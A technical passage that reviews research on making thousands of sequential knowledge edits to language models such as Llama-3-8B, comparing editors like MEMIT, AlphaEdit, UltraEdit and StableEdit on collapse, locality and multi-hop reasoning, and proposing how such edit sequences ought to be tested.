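In one of the longest comparisons, Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 20,877 edits to Llama3-8B, one at a time, using false facts from CounterFact. They tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods that restrain MEMIT-style updates, PRUNE and RECT. With all four methods, the model's scores on the GLUE-style tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits. Adding norm anchoring to AlphaEdit kept scores on most tasks stable to the end, although the model became noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases.

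The usual CounterFact scores make this kind of collapse look milder than it is. Efficacy counts how often the new object is more probable than the old one after the edited prompt, while specificity counts how often the old object is more probable after prompts about similar subjects. If a collapsed model's output no longer depends on the prompt, the new object will be more probable equally often in both cases, so the two scores will add up to 100%. After the full run, MEMIT had an efficacy of 51.0% and a specificity of 49.0%, and RECT had 49.9% and 50.1%. On ZsRE, where the model has to produce the exact answer, both methods scored below 1%.

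Even with anchoring, specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.8% before any edits to 60.4% after the full run, a large loss that didn't show up in the language tasks, where results stayed stable. With MEMIT, anchoring only delayed the collapse. The combined editing score was first measured at 60 or below after 1,500 edits, compared with 400 without anchoring. Controlling the length of the new values evidently doesn't prevent collapse with every editor.

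ENCORE, the method that Gupta and colleagues propose, also limits norms and stops strengthening a new fact once it is the model's most probable answer. Without this early stopping, MEMIT gave new facts an average probability of 77% on Llama3-8B, compared with 49% for facts learned in training. Gupta and colleagues report 10,000 edits without loss of performance on other tasks. But when Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran ENCORE on a longer stream of real changes to Wikidata, it collapsed at around 25,000 edits. By 32,541 edits it gave only 4.8% of the new answers, compared with 76.8% when they added norm anchoring. A test that ends before a collapse therefore gives only a lower bound on how many edits a method can withstand.

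UltraEdit has gone furthest. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, compute each update from the model's hidden state and the gradient for the wanted answer. They first rescale both using averages over all the edits so far:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $z$ contains the hidden state and gradient, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. After two million edits, LLaMA-3-8B scored 83.5% on the new facts. Its general abilities were almost unchanged after 20,000 edits, but Gu and colleagues did not test them at two million.

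In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that with this rescaling, early edits can help later ones. Edits in the second half of a run worked better when the model had already received the first half than when editing began at the midpoint. They attribute this to more accurate running averages. Their editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with some warm-up edits, and it outperformed UltraEdit after 500,000 edits on three models. On LLaMA-3-8B, StableEdit scored 72.4% on the new facts, compared with 69.0% for UltraEdit.

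It is less clear that the rescaling prevents damage. Without it, UltraEdit averaged 36.15% on ZsRE across three models, the same as the unedited models' average in Ma and colleagues' paper, so the edits had failed to take effect rather than caused the collapse that both papers describe. Freezing the running averages did cause a collapse, to 1.1%, so keeping them up to date matters.

Ma and colleagues also prove that, on average, updates stay bounded in size and become nearly orthogonal for unrelated edits. However, they assume that the gradient distribution drifts less and less over time, which is close to assuming stability. Bounded updates can also add up to a large change. For example, the sum of 10,000 orthogonal updates of norm 1 has a norm of 100.

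### Sequential edits that equal one batch

An editor that receives all the facts together can find one change to the weights that suits them all. Liu, Liu and colleagues show how to get the same result when the facts arrive one at a time. For the first $j$ facts, the best change to the original weights $W_0$ is

$$\Delta_j = B_j A_j^{-1}, \quad A_j = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_i k_i^\top + \lambda_2 K_0 K_0^\top, \quad B_j = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{j} (v_i - W_0 k_i) k_i^\top.$$

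Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and wanted value of fact $i$, $K_0$ contains keys for knowledge to preserve, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the edits against that knowledge. A new fact adds one term to each sum, so the editor can update $A_j$ and the weights without storing every earlier fact. The order of the edits doesn't affect the result, because a sum is the same in any order. The method also avoids the feedback loop, because it computes every wanted value using the original weights.

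The equivalence is exact only if the edits change a single layer, or if each layer has its own independent objective. Rounding errors can also accumulate. These are the results for a MEMIT version of the method on Qwen3-8B, with one CounterFact edit at a time:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer produced | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| New answer produced after a paraphrase | 54.4% | 49.0% |
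| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Sentiment of reviews (SST) | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Norm of the matrix in layer 4 | 170 | 212 |

The model did not collapse, but locality was very low from the first checkpoint. Liu, Liu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated inputs that still get the original output. By that definition, the score would mean that the edits changed the answers to nearly nine in ten unrelated inputs. If the answers were instead scored against the dataset's labels, the unedited model might also do badly. Testing the unedited model on the same questions would show which reading is right.

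### Why results for the same editor differ

Published scores for AlphaEdit on ZsRE range from 22% to 91%, all with Llama-3-8B models:

| Experiment | Edits | Edits per update | New answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 19,086 | 1 | 22.3% |
| Gu and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 | 74.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 | 100 | 86.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 90.6% |

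The number of facts per update probably explains much of the gap. The weights changed 19,086 times in the first experiment and only 100 times in the last. The same difference may explain why AlphaEdit's GLUE scores collapsed within about 4,000 edits in one paper and after 8,000 in the other. A report on a long run should therefore state the number of edits and the number of updates.

Batch size can't explain all the differences in scores. Gu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used the same number of edits and the same batch size, yet their scores differ by 12 points. The model matters too, since Liu, Zhu and colleagues got 97.3% with AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, even with one edit per update. Some published numbers may also be wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report the same three ZsRE scores for UltraEdit on Qwen2.5 as on GPT-J, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

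### Chains fail before single facts

GLUE tasks require only one judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences, so they provide little evidence about chains of reasoning. Multi-step questions can reveal failures that tests of recall miss. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit still gave 63.2% of the new answers after about 17,000 edits from the Wikidata stream, but it answered only 0.01% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

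Edited models can also start failing such questions much earlier. On MQuAKE, Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's accuracy peaked at 19.3% after 700 edits and was below 5% by 1,400. With norm anchoring, it was still 17.5% after 3,000 edits. Conflicts between MQuAKE cases may partly explain why accuracy was low even when it was stable.

Even the most durable editing methods improve multi-hop accuracy much less than recall of the edited facts. On Mistral-7B, StableEdit scored 78.9% on the edited facts and 37.2% on multi-hop questions. The version without rescaling, which left the model almost unedited, scored 39.1% and 29.9%. The edits therefore added about 40 points to recall but only about 7 to multi-hop accuracy.

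Accuracy on problems unrelated to the edited facts needs a separate test. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on reasoning models, ROME lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.7 points after ten edits and to almost zero after 100, while AlphaEdit hardly changed it. But an editor that preserves a model's existing reasoning can still fail to connect new facts to it. After the whole ZsRE stream, Llama-3.1-8B edited with AlphaEdit recalled 69.5% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions about their consequences.

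### How to test a sequence of edits

A sequential test should measure the model repeatedly, since the model can collapse suddenly. Checkpoints after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 edits, and so on, cover a long run with few measurements, with extra ones added wherever a score starts to fall.

At each checkpoint, the tester should test earlier edits as well as the latest. An average of 80% after 1,000 edits could mean that most edits of every age still work, or that the first 200 no longer work at all. To separate edits that stopped working from those that never worked, the tester can record which questions the model answers correctly right after each edit and what share of those it still answers correctly later.

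The order of the edits can also change the result. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sorted 4,000 CounterFact edits by how large a change each required in the original model. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits, the combined score was 82.8 with the smallest changes first and 54.7 with the largest first. After 4,000, it was between 50 and 53 in every order, so the order affected only how soon the model collapsed. With norm anchoring, the scores at 1,500 edits differed by less than three points between orders. A tester should try several random orders and at least one that puts the largest changes first.

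The same edits should also go into a fresh copy of the model as one batch. If that copy does equally badly, the edits may conflict, or there may be too many for the method. If it does much better, the damage comes from making the edits in turn. For LoRA, both versions should have the same total number of training steps.

The norm of each edited matrix and the divergence on ordinary text take little compute to track, and a sudden rise in either is a reason to run the full tests early. No single threshold suits every editor. AlphaEdit models collapsed in runs where the norm only doubled, while MEMIT's norm grew more than tenfold. The tester can use a pilot run to find out which measurement changes before performance does.

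A run of edits to reasoning patterns would be much shorter than 20,000, because ContextHub has only 256 templates. But each of these edits has done far more than 0.05% damage, so ten or twenty in turn may be enough to show whether losses accumulate. The tester should also mix the answers that the edits teach. If ten edits in a row teach "False", the model may drift towards that answer, and a later run of "N/A" edits could hide the drift.

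### Questions that need two edited rules

Two edited rules can each survive on their own and still fail together. Suppose the first edit teaches the mountain pattern, and the second corrects the aneurysm mistake, so that the model no longer rules something out when only one of its two possible signs is missing. A pair of questions can test both:

| Premises | Did the gardener come? |
|---|---|
| If it rained or the sprinkler ran, the lawn is wet. The lawn is not wet. If the gardener came, the sprinkler ran or someone cut the hedge. Nobody cut the hedge. | False |
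| The same, without "Nobody cut the hedge." | N/A |

In both versions, the first rule shows that the sprinkler did not run. In the first version, both signs of the gardener are missing, so the gardener did not come. In the second version, someone may have cut the hedge, so we can't tell whether the gardener came.

The pattern of errors suggests which edit the model has lost. Without the first rule, the model can't work out whether the sprinkler ran and will probably answer "N/A" to both versions. If the old aneurysm mistake has returned, it will probably answer "False" to both. A model should pass only if it gets both versions right.

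The tester can try such pairs on four copies of the model: one unedited, one given the first edit and then the second, one given them in reverse order, and one given both in a single batch. Each copy should also answer questions that need only one of the rules. If a copy scores 80% on one rule and 90% on the other but gets far fewer than 72% (80% of 90%) of the combined questions right, it has probably kept both rules but can't combine them.
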